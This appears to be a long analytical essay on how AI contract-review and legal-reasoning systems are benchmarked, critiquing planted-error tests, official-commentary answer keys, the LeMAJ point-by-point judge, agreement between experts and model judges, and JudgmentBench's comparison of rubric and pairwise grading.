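Another problem is that the benchmark was built with two of the models it tests: Gemini 2.0 Flash, which generated the changes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which filtered them. The other models tested were GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3. The filter kept only contradictions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could recognize when shown where to look, so the benchmark contains few that this model would reject or misinterpret. People who plant errors are also limited to defects they can think of, but ContractScrub's lawyers weren't tested on the errors they planted.

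### When the original contract already has defects

In the simplest test in *Better Call CLAUSE*, a model says whether a document contains any discrepancy. The test uses original and altered contracts, and the scoring appears to treat the originals as free of defects. When the errors planted in CUAD contracts were ambiguities that conflict with a law, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 91.8 percent recall, 48.7 percent precision and 48.1 percent accuracy.

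It follows from these three figures that about half the documents were originals and that Gemini answered "yes" for about 95 percent of them, slightly more often than for the altered contracts. Its F1 was 0.637, lower than the score of about 0.66 that a program would have got by answering "yes" every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash still had the highest F1 of the four models in seven of the ten categories of change in CUAD contracts.

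On this reading, the model cannot detect planted errors. But many of its "yes" answers about the originals may have been correct, because CUAD's contracts come from companies' securities filings, and lawyers make mistakes in those too. A study of such filings by Spellbook, which sells AI software for contracts, found drafting errors in 60 percent of the contracts (Canadian Lawyer, *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*). Spellbook's own account, *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors*, adds that many of the errors were minor. One contract in 40 had a high-risk error, one that substantially changed the agreement to a party's disadvantage.

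Spellbook has an interest in finding errors, so 60 percent may be too high. If the figure is right for CUAD, and Gemini answered "yes" equally often for sound and flawed originals, then about 80 percent of its "yes" answers were correct, not 49 percent. Recall also becomes doubtful, because a yes-or-no answer about a whole contract doesn't show which error Gemini found. It may have answered "yes" to an altered contract because of an old mistake and missed the planted one.

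Asking for the location of each defect solves part of this problem. Suppose a contract has 10 planted errors and 4 old ones that nobody recorded. A model flags 12 passages, of which 8 are planted errors, 3 are old errors and 1 is sound. If only planted errors count, the 3 old errors are scored as false positives and precision is 8/12 (0.67). The model's real precision is 11/12 (0.92). Recall hardly changes, from 8/10 (0.80) to 11/14 (0.79).

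Recall on planted errors is a sensible headline measure for ContractScrub because it doesn't depend on whether the annotators found every mistake already in the contracts. Having lawyers record those mistakes first means fewer correct findings count as false alarms. Some still will, because a lawyer checking a long contract for small slips will miss some, and those are likely to be the hardest to see. As models improve, more of their apparent false alarms will be real defects, as happened with the newest models on CUAD.

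A model that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall, however. Researchers could report the number of flags per contract beside recall, or have a lawyer check a sample of the flags that don't match a planted error. They could also run the model on the contract before and after planting the error. Any new flags in the altered version probably result from the planted error, since flags unrelated to it would tend to appear both times.

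### How planted errors differ from real ones

ContractScrub averages 69 items per contract. Canadian Lawyer reports that in Spellbook's study, the organization with the most issues averaged three per contract. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap is wide enough to affect how useful a model looks. Suppose a model finds 45 of the 69 defects in one contract and raises 20 false alarms. Its precision is 45/65, or 0.69. If it finds two of the three defects in another contract and again raises 20 false alarms, its precision is 2/22, or 0.09, and a lawyer would soon stop reading its reports.

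Planted errors can also be easier than real ones. Examples in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, show how much difficulty can vary. One faulty sentence gives the planned duration of a drinking-water project as "180 hours" instead of 180 calendar days, which most readers would find odd without knowing any law. Another cites the wrong statute to define "basic medical insurance", which takes legal knowledge to notice. A third forbids a purchaser to impose unreasonable conditions "except in special circumstances". The benchmark classes this as an error of ambiguity, but a purchaser might have asked for that exception.

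A model's score on planted errors can be used to estimate how many old defects it missed, but only if the old defects were as easy to find as the planted ones. Suppose a model finds 80 percent of the planted errors, and lawyers confirm 12 of its other findings as genuine old defects. The estimate would then be that the contract had 12/0.8, or 15, old defects, three of which the model missed. But the old defects are probably harder to find, since the people who wrote, negotiated and signed the contract had already missed them.

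Models may also have seen the original contracts in training, since CUAD is public and *Thomson* warns that published benchmarks can end up in the training data of later models. A model that remembered a contract's original wording could notice a planted change without following the contract's logic, but that memory wouldn't help it review a client's unpublished draft.

Most importantly, clerical errors are a small part of contract review. Clause 9.2 could use the right defined term and have correct cross-references, yet still leave the buyer with a liability cap of three months' fees. Researchers can also plant unfavorable terms, but then someone must decide which terms are unfavorable and to which party.

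### Official commentary as an answer key

*XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026), which presents a small open model for Japanese law, builds a test of contract review from twelve of the model contracts that the Japan Patent Office and Japan's economy ministry publish for collaborations. The published contracts include confidentiality agreements, joint research agreements and licences. A lawyer-supervised committee drafted them, with a commentary that explains what matters in the clauses and why, and suggests alternatives.

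The model under test receives a business scenario and one clause that the other side has proposed. Acting as counsel for a start-up, it must list the risks and negotiation points and rewrite the clause. Claude Opus 5.5 condensed the commentary on each clause into three to six points, under instructions to add nothing of its own and to leave out generic advice. Opus then judged which of those points each answer covered. Shin held back 93 of the 189 clauses for testing.

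A commentary like this is cheap to use because a government has already paid the experts and allows others to reuse their work. Shin spent about $70 on judging and reference answers for the entire study, which also covered bar exams and other tasks. By comparison, CUAD's creators valued their annotations at $2 million. The commentary also gives reasons, which CUAD's annotations do not, and the committee wrote it without seeing any model's answers, so no model's style could have influenced it.

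One test clause, from a trademark licence, requires the licensee to try to comply with trademark law, to get the licensor's consent before using the mark on similar goods, and to avoid conduct that would damage the brand. According to the commentary, the consent requirement exists because misuse by the licensee would let anyone demand cancellation of the trademark's registration. Opus covered all three requirements. XLaw-JP-27B covered only the third, and also flagged missing royalties, an unclear term and weak quality control.

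A planted-error test could hardly include this question, because the clause has no defect. The points explain why the clause's protections are there, which a lawyer needs to know before trading one away.

Shin notes that the points in the commentary emphasize consequences specific to start-ups, such as how a term would affect a later sale of the company, a stock-market listing or its intellectual property strategy. If a research agreement gives all inventions to the larger partner, counsel for a start-up should warn that investors may lose interest in a company that doesn't own its technology. But counsel for the larger partner would want to keep the term, and a university might care mostly about the right to publish. Because of this bias, an excellent answer written for either of them could score close to zero.

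Even for a start-up, the test gives no credit for a sound point that the committee left out. Opus also raised the danger that the trademark could become a generic word, which the three points don't mention. Its overall score of 0.475 therefore means that it covered slightly less than half of what the committee chose to explain, not that it missed half the risks. The score may also be too high, because Opus wrote the points from the commentary, graded the answers and supplied the best ones. Shin warns that it may have favored its own work. The commentary is public, so a model that had memorized it could score 1.0 without reviewing anything.

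### Training on planted problems

Shin also planted problems, but used them to train a model rather than to test one. The problems were 26 types of one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party, payment later than 60 days and unilateral price cuts. For each type, a good review had to make three points. Shin inserted the problems into 322 sound clauses, most of them from other government model contracts.

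The planting didn't always succeed. Qwen3.8-27B, the model to be trained, checked 1,094 altered clauses and confirmed the intended problem in 897. It was then given the required points and wrote reviews, 373 of which covered them all. After training on these reviews and earlier training material, the model took the commentary test.

| System | Share of commentary points covered |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.475 |
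| Qwen3.8-27B with a search of statutes | 0.270 |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained on planted problems | 0.242 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.240 |
| XLaw-JP-27B, after a second round of planting | 0.240 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.228 |

The training raised the score by 0.002, or about one point in the whole test. Letting the untrained model look up statutes helped more. Shin concludes that skill at spotting planted problems does not transfer to the commentary's points, and attributes this to those points' focus on start-ups.

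The second round of training casts doubt on this explanation. It used 557 reviews and 34 types of problem, including some about start-ups and intellectual property, but the score stayed at 0.240. The model was also weakest on clauses that someone had changed to disadvantage the client, which training on the planted problems should have taught it to handle.

The model may never have learned to spot planted problems. Shin reports no score on fresh planted problems, before or after training. The model was also given the required points when it wrote its own training reviews, so it may have learned how a good review reads without learning to find the problem unaided. Testing it on clauses with newly planted problems would distinguish the two explanations. If it improved greatly on those clauses but not on the commentary, that would show that the two tests measure different skills. If it improved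 on neither, that would show only that the training had failed.

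## Checking an answer point by point: LeMAJ

In the Japanese commentary test, a committee set the scoring points before any model answered. LeMAJ, short for "Legal LLM-as-a-Judge", doesn't need a list of points or a reference answer written in advance. A language model splits the answer into separate statements, tags each one, and adds any points it identifies as missing.

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) present the method in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*. They worked at Amazon Web Services and Robin AI, a start-up that sold contract-review software. Wong and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that language models could check reviews of construction contracts, but LeMAJ draws on how lawyers check each other's work and on earlier methods for grading summaries. Robin AI has since broken up. According to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Brings Former Robin AI Legal Tech Employees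 Into Fold* (2026), Microsoft hired at least 18 of its former employees, two of whom co-wrote the LeMAJ paper.

### How lawyers check an answer

Before designing LeMAJ, the researchers asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work and what makes it satisfactory. The most senior had been qualified for five years.

One lawyer compares each sentence of the answer with the relevant part of the contract. Another picks out the key elements and checks that the answer includes them all, so if there are five exceptions, it should contain all five. A third checks that the answer addresses the question and follows each citation to its clause. This lawyer then searches the contract for keywords to find anything the answer missed, and finally scrolls through the whole contract again. The fourth also follows the citations and looks for gaps, and considers how separate provisions affect each other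 and whether the report suits the client.

Three of the four lawyers described checking whether the statements are true, and three described looking for omissions. Omissions take more work to find because there is no citation to click. LeMAJ automates both checks and also checks whether each statement is relevant to the question. It doesn't cover the fourth lawyer's concern for the client, because the model receives the contract, the question and the answer, but no playbook.

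### From tags to scores

In a single prompt, the model splits the answer into self-contained statements, which Enguehard and colleagues call Legal Data Points, and tags them:

- **Incorrect:** the statement is false or made up.
- **Irrelevant:** the statement is true but doesn't help to answer the question.
- **Correct:** the statement is true and relevant.
- **Missing:** the answer should have included this point but didn't. The model writes these points itself.

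Four formulas turn the number of points with each tag into scores:

Correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)

Recall = correct / (correct + missing)

F1 = harmonic mean of precision and recall

F1 serves as the relevance score. In the paper's main example, the question is what the payment terms of a services contract are.

| Point | Tag |
|---|---|
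| The payment terms depend on the schedule in the Statement of Services. | Correct |
| Invoices are due within 45 days of receipt. | Correct |
| An order form may set different terms. | Irrelevant |
| The supplier may suspend its services if payment is late, unless the payment is in dispute. | Missing |

Correctness is 2/2, or 1. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67.

The "irrelevant" tag is hard to defend. The 45-day period applies only if the order form doesn't provide otherwise, so a customer who overlooks a 30-day period in the order form will pay late. Changing the tag to "correct" raises precision to 1, recall to 3/4 and F1 to 0.86. The "missing" tag is debatable too, because a right to suspend services is arguably a consequence of late payment and not a payment term. The table shows F1 for each combination of views.

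| | Suspension is missing | Suspension is not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order form is irrelevant | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Order form is relevant | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Four graders could give these four scores even if they agreed on what the contract and the answer say. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) includes relevance among the rating tasks that can have several correct ratings, depending on how the rater interprets the instructions.

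The score also depends on how the model divides the answer. If it split the 45-day point into one point for the length of the period and another for when it starts, there would be three correct points and F1 would be 0.75. When the researchers compared LeMAJ's tags with those of legal experts, they traced 34 of its 212 errors to different splits. The largest group, 90 errors, came from LeMAJ being too lenient about how much detail a point needed.

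The formula for F1 doesn't include false statements. An answer with one correct point, nine false ones and nothing missing would have an F1 of 1.00 but a correctness of 0.10, so neither score is safe to use alone. All points also carry the same weight, as issues do in an ordinary F1 score.

### Correlation with experts' scores

To test LeMAJ, Enguehard and colleagues compared its scores with those of legal experts, who rated each answer's correctness and relevance on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. Some answers were about Robin AI's own test contracts, which included nine types, such as leases and non-disclosure agreements. The rest were about 12 contracts from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests. LeMAJ used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the answers, which an earlier version of the same model had written. Using different versions was meant to keep the judge from favoring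 its own answers, but two versions of one model may well share tendencies.

The researchers also tried older word-overlap metrics, which need a reference answer. BLEU measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the reference, and ROUGE measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the answer. Neither measures meaning. Suppose the reference is "Payment is due within 45 days of receipt of the invoice." The wrong answer "Payment is due within 60 days of receipt of the invoice" shares 10 of its 11 words with the reference. The right answer "The customer has 45 days to pay after the invoice arrives" shares only 4 of its 11.

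The table gives each method's Pearson correlation with the experts' scores. A Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. BERTScore compares embeddings instead of exact words, and DeepEval is a toolkit with ready-made model judges.

| Method | Relevance, Robin AI | Relevance, LegalBench | Correctness, Robin AI | Correctness, LegalBench |
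|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU and ROUGE | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.14 to 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| BERTScore | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| DeepEval | 0.00 to 0.05 | −0.13 to 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| LeMAJ | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.70 |

LeMAJ has the highest correlation in every column, but most of them are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. LeMAJ's scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in the experts' correctness scores on Robin AI's data, and 12 to 14 percent of the variation in their relevance scores on either dataset.

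The exception is correctness on LegalBench, where the share is 49 percent. The models made so few mistakes there that the researchers added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers of their own to the 150 originals. Deliberate mistakes are often easy to spot, and a judge that catches them will have a high correlation even if it can't rank the other 150 answers. The 0.26 on Robin AI's data is probably a better guide to how LeMAJ handles the mistakes models actually make.

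Splitting answers into points doesn't guarantee a better match with experts. *Thomson* compares several judges with four experienced legal experts. RAGChecker, a tool that checks answers claim by claim, and a judge that scored whole answers both had correlations of between 0.31 and 0.38 with the experts.

### When almost every answer is correct

LeMAJ also had a "bucketed accuracy" of 95 percent for correctness on Robin AI's data. The researchers rounded each LeMAJ score down to the nearest quarter and counted how often it equaled the expert's score. But they report that typically more than 90 percent of the answers were fully correct, so a program that gave every answer a 1 would also have scored more than 90 percent.

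On LegalBench, a program that marked every answer fully relevant would have beaten LeMAJ on relevance. It would have been right for the 48.2 percent of answers that the experts considered fully relevant, while LeMAJ was right for 35 percent. Enguehard and colleagues use this argument to dismiss DeepEval's better accuracy on relevance, since DeepEval gave nearly every answer close to full marks. The same argument applies to LeMAJ's 95 percent accuracy on correctness.

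Correlation reveals when a judge's scores hardly vary, though it can't be calculated if they don't vary at all. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the model judge gave all 15 model-written solutions the same score on some criteria, so the correlation was undefined.

The tags on individual points have the same problem. In one set of Robin AI's answers, legal experts tagged 2,144 points, including points the answers had left out, and marked only 24 as incorrect. The researchers trained Haiku, a smaller Claude model, on experts' tags to make the judging cheaper. The trained model matched about 82 percent of the experts' tags without marking any point as incorrect.

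Three trained models that voted on each tag matched the experts' tags 85 percent of the time and marked one point as incorrect. The researchers then trained two of the three on additional answers with planted mistakes, and let an "incorrect" tag from any model override the vote. Agreement with the experts fell by less than one percentage point, and the panel marked 20 points as incorrect. The paper doesn't show how many of these were among the 24 that the experts marked as incorrect. A client worried mainly about false statements would probably still prefer this panel.

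Omissions were the main fault of these answers. The experts tagged 857 points as missing, or 40 percent of the total, and far fewer as false. Missing points are also the hardest for a model to judge without a reference answer, because it has to work out what a complete answer would contain.

### How far two experts agreed

The weak correlations for relevance may not be entirely due to LeMAJ. Enguehard and colleagues had two legal experts grade the 150 original LegalBench answers, once on the five-step scale and once by tagging the points that LeMAJ had split. On correctness, agreement between the experts rose from 0.77 with the scale to 0.88 with the tags. On relevance, it was 0.53 with the scale and 0.54 with the tags.

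These figures appear to be the share of questions on which the experts agreed, with no correction for chance. For example, agreement on 19 questions about co-promotion agreements rose from 0.579 to 0.789, which are 11/19 and 15/19. By the same conversion, the experts agreed on correctness for 115 of the 150 answers with the scale and 132 with the tags. On relevance, they agreed on 80 with the scale and 81 with the tags.

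The gain on correctness is large enough to matter, but some of it may come from the change of scale. An expert using the five-step scale might call an answer "mostly correct" because it omits something. With the tags, an omission lowers only the relevance score, so two experts who find no false statement both give a correctness score of exactly 1. Because most of the answers were fully correct, the experts would also often have agreed by chance.

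The tags at least show where experts disagree about relevance. The paper prints LeMAJ's and an expert's tags for an answer about a contract's effective date. The answer made four points: the contract doesn't define the date, the parties entered into it on August 24, 1995, the licence began on August 1, and a lawyer should look into the discrepancy. One set of tags marks all four points as correct, for an F1 of 1.00. The other marks only the August 1 date as correct and the rest as irrelevant, for an F1 of 0.40. A team that saw these tags could decide whether its reports should mention such discrepancies and put the decision in the instructions, whereas two scores on a five-step scale would not have shown what it needed to decide.

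### Expert hours and triage

The researchers propose using LeMAJ to decide which answers an expert needs to read. The expert would skip any answer with a correctness score of 1 and a relevance score of at least 0.80 (0.85 on LegalBench).

The LeMAJ paper estimates savings of up to 50 percent of review time on Robin AI's data and up to 30 percent on LegalBench. Robin AI's *Earning Your Confidence* (2025), a post on the company's website, gives about 80 and 50 percent for the same datasets and doesn't explain the difference. The paper's tables of hours support neither 80 nor 50 percent as an overall figure.

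| | Robin AI's data | LegalBench, reviewer A | LegalBench, reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to review every answer | 107 | 8.25 | 7.55 |
| Estimated hours after triage | about 74 | 5.45 | 4.98 |
| Saving | 31% | 34% | 34% |

The 50 percent in the paper applies to one type of contract, non-disclosure agreements. For limited partnership agreements the saving was about 13 percent.

Even 34 percent is probably too high. On LegalBench, 51 of the 150 answers passed triage, and the estimate assumes they would have taken 34 percent of the experts' review time. But answers that pass are likely to be short and simple, such as the name of the contract or the governing law, and quick for an expert to check. The researchers could instead have added up the time experts had spent on those 51 answers.

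The evidence for the rule is that experts rated the skipped answers highly. On LegalBench, these answers averaged 0.96 for correctness and 0.86 for relevance, and on Robin AI's data the averages for each contract type were at least 0.97 and 0.91. The high correctness is weak evidence, because more than 90 percent of all answers were fully correct and a random selection might have scored about as well. The averages also don't show how serious individual errors were. The 51 skipped LegalBench answers fell about two points short of a perfect total for correctness, which could mean that eight were "mostly correct" or that two were completely wrong.

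A larger problem is that the rule depends on relevance, and the two experts agreed on relevance for barely half of the answers. With the paper's tags, the payment-terms answer has an F1 of 0.67 and goes to an expert. Changing one debatable tag, so that the order form counts as relevant, raises F1 to 0.86. The answer then passes under either threshold without a lawyer reading it, although it leaves out the supplier's right to suspend its services.

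The rule can also pass answers with serious omissions. F1 is at least 0.80 whenever the irrelevant and missing points together number no more than half the correct ones. If a lawyer is checking that all five exceptions are present, an answer that lists four of them has four correct points and one missing. Its F1 is 0.89, so it would pass even if the fifth exception removed the cap on liability. Sending every answer with a missing point to an expert would be safer, but it would reduce the savings if missing points were as common as they were in this study.

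### Validating a model judge: LexRubric

The results for relevance show that a model judge's agreement with experts is hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agree with each other. If two experts agree on only half of the answers, no judge can match both of them on more than half.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) face this difficulty in *LEXRUBRIC*, a benchmark of 649 open-ended questions about Chinese law. Legal experts wrote 12,337 yes-or-no criteria for the answers, an average of 19 per question. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, in a question about a disputed loan, an answer loses 8 points if it assumes that the parties agreed on a loan. An answer's score is its total divided by the maximum possible. The model judge, Qwen3.6-27B, only decides whether the answer meets each criterion, whereas LeMAJ also has to come up with the points that an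 answer leaves out.

The researchers paid about $154,000, or $177 per question, for reference answers and criteria for 872 questions, some of which they later dropped. They paid each expert only about $1.50 per question to apply the criteria. If that covers all six models' answers to a question, the expert made roughly 114 yes-or-no decisions for $1.50, so it is doubtful that each decision got much thought.

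Three experts applied the criteria to six models' answers to 50 questions. On average, the judge agreed with an expert on 79.4 percent of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.589. McHugh puts little confidence in results with a kappa below 0.60, and this one falls just short. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge aligns well with the experts, but they don't report how well the experts agreed with each other. The judge was as good as another expert if the kappa between experts was also about 0.59, but much worse if it was 0.90.

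The judge was more reliable for ranking models. It ordered 90 percent of model pairs the same way the experts did. Three other model judges ranked all 18 models in the benchmark almost exactly as Qwen3.6-27B did, but their scores differed. The top model scored 75.2 percent with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and 67.8 percent with Kimi K2.6, so the choice of judge could decide whether a model reached a pass mark of 70 percent.

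*LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal consultations, includes the comparison that *LEXRUBRIC* lacks. Across three tasks, two experts agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.91, and the judge agreed with their final labels slightly less, at 0.85. One of the tasks was only to say whether a client's question contained enough information to answer. Narrow questions like this generally seem to help agreement. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), Korean lawyers agreed strongly when they only had to say whether an answer mentioned an issue and reached the right conclusion on it. Strong models agreed with the lawyers fairly well on these questions, and weaker models agreed less.

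A single agreement figure also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of answers about statutes, the judge agreed with human raters on 88.3 percent of the answers, failed 10.8 percent that the humans had accepted, and passed only 0.9 percent that they had rejected. A judge this strict would suit triage, because most of its mistakes would just give an expert some extra reading. A lenient judge with the same overall agreement would let wrong answers through unread, and leniency was LeMAJ's most common fault.

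Adding more judges doesn't help if they all err in the same direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians judged whether 50 answers handled missing information appropriately. One accepted 52 percent and the other 70 percent. All four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician.

### When experts split: the Thai bar exam

Experts can also disagree because the grading rules allow more than one reading. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) examine such a case in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Three examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. All had the question, a model answer and the official grading rules.

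The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, works for any number of raters and counts small disagreements less than large ones. On the 15 answers, the examiners had an alpha of 0.36, while three leading models had 0.77. On the ten answers to two of the questions, each group had 0.75. The whole difference came from the five answers to the remaining question, on which the examiners' alpha was −0.34.

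Three of those five answers caused most of the trouble. They responded to a question that was partly about whether a seller could demand payment from a company. The candidates reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the decisive section of the code, which protects people who deal with a company in good faith. The grading rules give 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify how to treat a missing citation.

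| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |

The examiners disagreed, though both readings fit the rules. Examiner A failed the reasoning because the candidate had not cited the section. Examiners B and C gave credit because the candidate had discussed good faith, even without citing the section.

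Of the 26 models, 22 gave these three answers an average score of at least 5, which the study counts as agreeing with B and C. Another three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, with an average of 2.33, but it gave one of the three answers 5.5, so no model consistently reproduced A's reading.

Some of these models agreed with the majority only in part. Four of the 22 averaged below 6, the lower end of the majority's range. On the first answer, the three models in the table rated the reasoning "acceptable", a middle category that no examiner used. GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 7.83, in line with the majority, but for different reasons. Its explanations described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, and it gave high marks anyway because the conclusion was right.

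Three answers to one question are also very little evidence, and only one examiner, A, is in the minority. A may have a considered view about citations or may just grade harshly. Akarajaradwong and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are small and that the exact figures would change if the study were repeated.

Their argument about how researchers choose judges doesn't depend on the exact figures. Suppose a benchmark uses the examiners' median as its answer key, which is 7 for the first answer. A judge that gives 7 matches the key, while one that gives 1, as A did, is six points off. If researchers keep the judge that agrees most with the key, they will tend to discard any judge that reads the rules as A does. The three leading models' alpha of 0.77 then shows that they agree with each other, but not that their reading of the rules is the only sound one.

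The study also tested the three models without the reference answer, which LeMAJ doesn't require. Their alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.47. The models differed more about what a good answer should contain, which a judge must also decide when it tags missing points.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026) propose a fairer way to validate judges in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, a study of software engineering. They first group the items by how well the human raters agreed. Within each group, they compare the judge with the raters' median, then compare each rater with the median of the others. Without this last comparison, a judge can look better than the humans because a median is smoother than any one person's ratings. On all three benchmarks, the best judge from the original study agreed less well with the median overall than a typical human rater did.

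The same procedure would suit contract review, but it needs more than two experts per answer. The LeMAJ study had only two, so removing one would leave a single opinion to compare with. The group's median may also be the wrong standard for a particular client. A company that wants every missing citation treated as a failure would do better with a judge whose verdicts match those of its own strictest reviewer, even if that judge scores poorly against a panel.

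## Scoring by rubric or comparing in pairs: JudgmentBench

Raters can apply a rubric consistently and still give the better of two answers the lower score if the rubric leaves out what makes that answer better. To test for this, researchers need answers whose order of quality they already know. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such answers for *JudgmentBench*, which they posted in May 2026 and revised in November. Practicing attorneys judged the answers both by scoring each one against a rubric and by choosing the better answer in a pair. The pairwise choices matched the intended order much more closely, although answer length may explain a good part of the difference.

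### Thirty tasks at three levels

The tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a test set from Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms. Fourteen concern litigation and 16 transactions. Yang and colleagues don't count the contract tasks, but seven or eight of the descriptions involve working from an agreement. In one, the model has to find the provisions of a services agreement that would be triggered by a change of control (a takeover of the company by a new owner). A buyer's lawyers need to know this before the purchase, because the other party to the agreement may have the right to end it. None of the descriptions mentions a playbook.

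Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. The prompts for a task differed only in the level of quality they requested: excellent, good or intermediate. The level applied to analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance together. Yang and colleagues generated 50 answers per level for each task. As a check, GPT-5.4 compared some of them and ranked the excellent answer above the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one above the intermediate one in 67.

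The 51 attorneys had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large law firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the rest. For each task, an attorney received one answer from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared them in three pairs. The attorney then switched methods for the next task. The attorneys produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices in 242 hours. Their time would cost $242,000 at the $1,000 an hour that Yang and colleagues assume.

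Harvey's experts, not the attorneys, wrote the rubrics, which have between 2 and 26 criteria. The rubric for the change-of-control task has three. As in *LEXRUBRIC*, an answer can also lose points, for example by inventing facts. Harvey divides the total by the number of positive points available, so if an answer earns 7 of 10 points and loses 2, its score is 0.50.

### How each method produces a ranking

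For the rubrics, Yang and colleagues averaged the scores at each level of a task and ranked the three averages. For the pairs, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each level a strength, θ, so that:

P(A beats B) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

If A's strength is 0.69 higher than B's, for example, A should win two-thirds of the time. Each attorney who compared a task's answers judged all three pairs, so this ranking is the same as ranking by number of wins.

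The researchers then compared each ranking with the intended one using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of levels (3), and d is the difference between a level's intended and actual ranks. Without ties, only four values are possible. The intended order gives 1, and swapping two neighboring levels gives 0.5. Moving the top level to the bottom, or the bottom to the top, gives −0.5, and the reverse order gives −1.

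JudgmentBench also reports a win rate, the share of individual comparisons that favored the answer from the higher level. For rubrics, each comparison used the scores one attorney gave to two answers, and a tie counted as half a win.

| | Pairs | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks that ranked good above intermediate | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
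| Tasks that ranked excellent above good | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Tasks that ranked excellent above intermediate | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

The two methods differed by 0.758 in rank correlation (95 percent confidence interval 0.494 to 1.021) and by 12.7 percentage points in win rate (interval 6.7 to 18.6). The interval around the win rate for pairwise comparison was 62.2 to 71.5 percent. On the transactional tasks, which include the contract work, the rank correlation was −0.09 for the rubric and 0.86 for pairwise comparison.

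### How 67 percent becomes 0.908

The rank correlations overstate the difference between the two methods for a single judgment. An attorney who compared two answers chose the intended one about two times in three. The rank correlation is much higher because it pools the choices of about 17 attorneys for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 people judge independently and each is right 67 percent of the time, the majority is right 93 percent of the time. In JudgmentBench, the pooled choices put two levels in the intended order in 82 of 90 cases, or 91 percent.

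If each judgment were right 54 percent of the time, the rate for rubrics, the majority of 17 judgments would be right only about 64 percent of the time. The averaged rubric scores were right in 51 of 90 cases, or 57 percent. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang points out that even attorneys who were right 51 percent of the time would produce a rank correlation of 1 if there were enough of them. At that rate, it would take almost 7,000 independent judgments on a pair for the majority to be right 95 percent of the time.

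Pooling many lawyers' choices to rank five tools should therefore be far more reliable than asking one associate to pick the better of two reports. The 67 percent figure applies to the single associate's choice.

Comparing reports in pairs also saves less time than you would expect from the median time per judgment when there are many reports. Three reports make three pairs, but six make 15 and ten make 45. At the median times, comparing every pair of six reports takes 29 minutes, about as long as scoring each report once. With ten reports it takes 86 minutes, compared with 47 for the rubric. However, researchers can choose to compare only some of the pairs, and no one has to write a rubric first.

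### The same attorneys, two questions

Yang and colleagues might have concluded from the rubric scores alone that experienced attorneys can barely tell an excellent answer from an intermediate one, but the same attorneys looked like excellent judges, at least as a group, when they compared answers in pairs.

The invented liability clause shows how this might happen. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of the four criteria suggested earlier, from identifying clause 9.2 to proposing a longer period. One report meets all four in its opening paragraph and advises the buyer not to sign until the cap changes. Another makes the same four points in item 19 of a list of 25 risks, most of them trivial. Both get full marks, but most lawyers would probably rather send the first to a client.

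Ties like this were common in JudgmentBench. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from two levels on a single criterion, both answers earned the same points in about 75 percent of cases. The answer from the higher level earned more points in 13 to 14 percent of cases and fewer in 11 to 12 percent. The researchers also classified 84 criteria from five of the rubrics. Most matched one of the six qualities in the prompts, usually completeness, so an answer with better judgment or more nuance had few ways to earn extra points.

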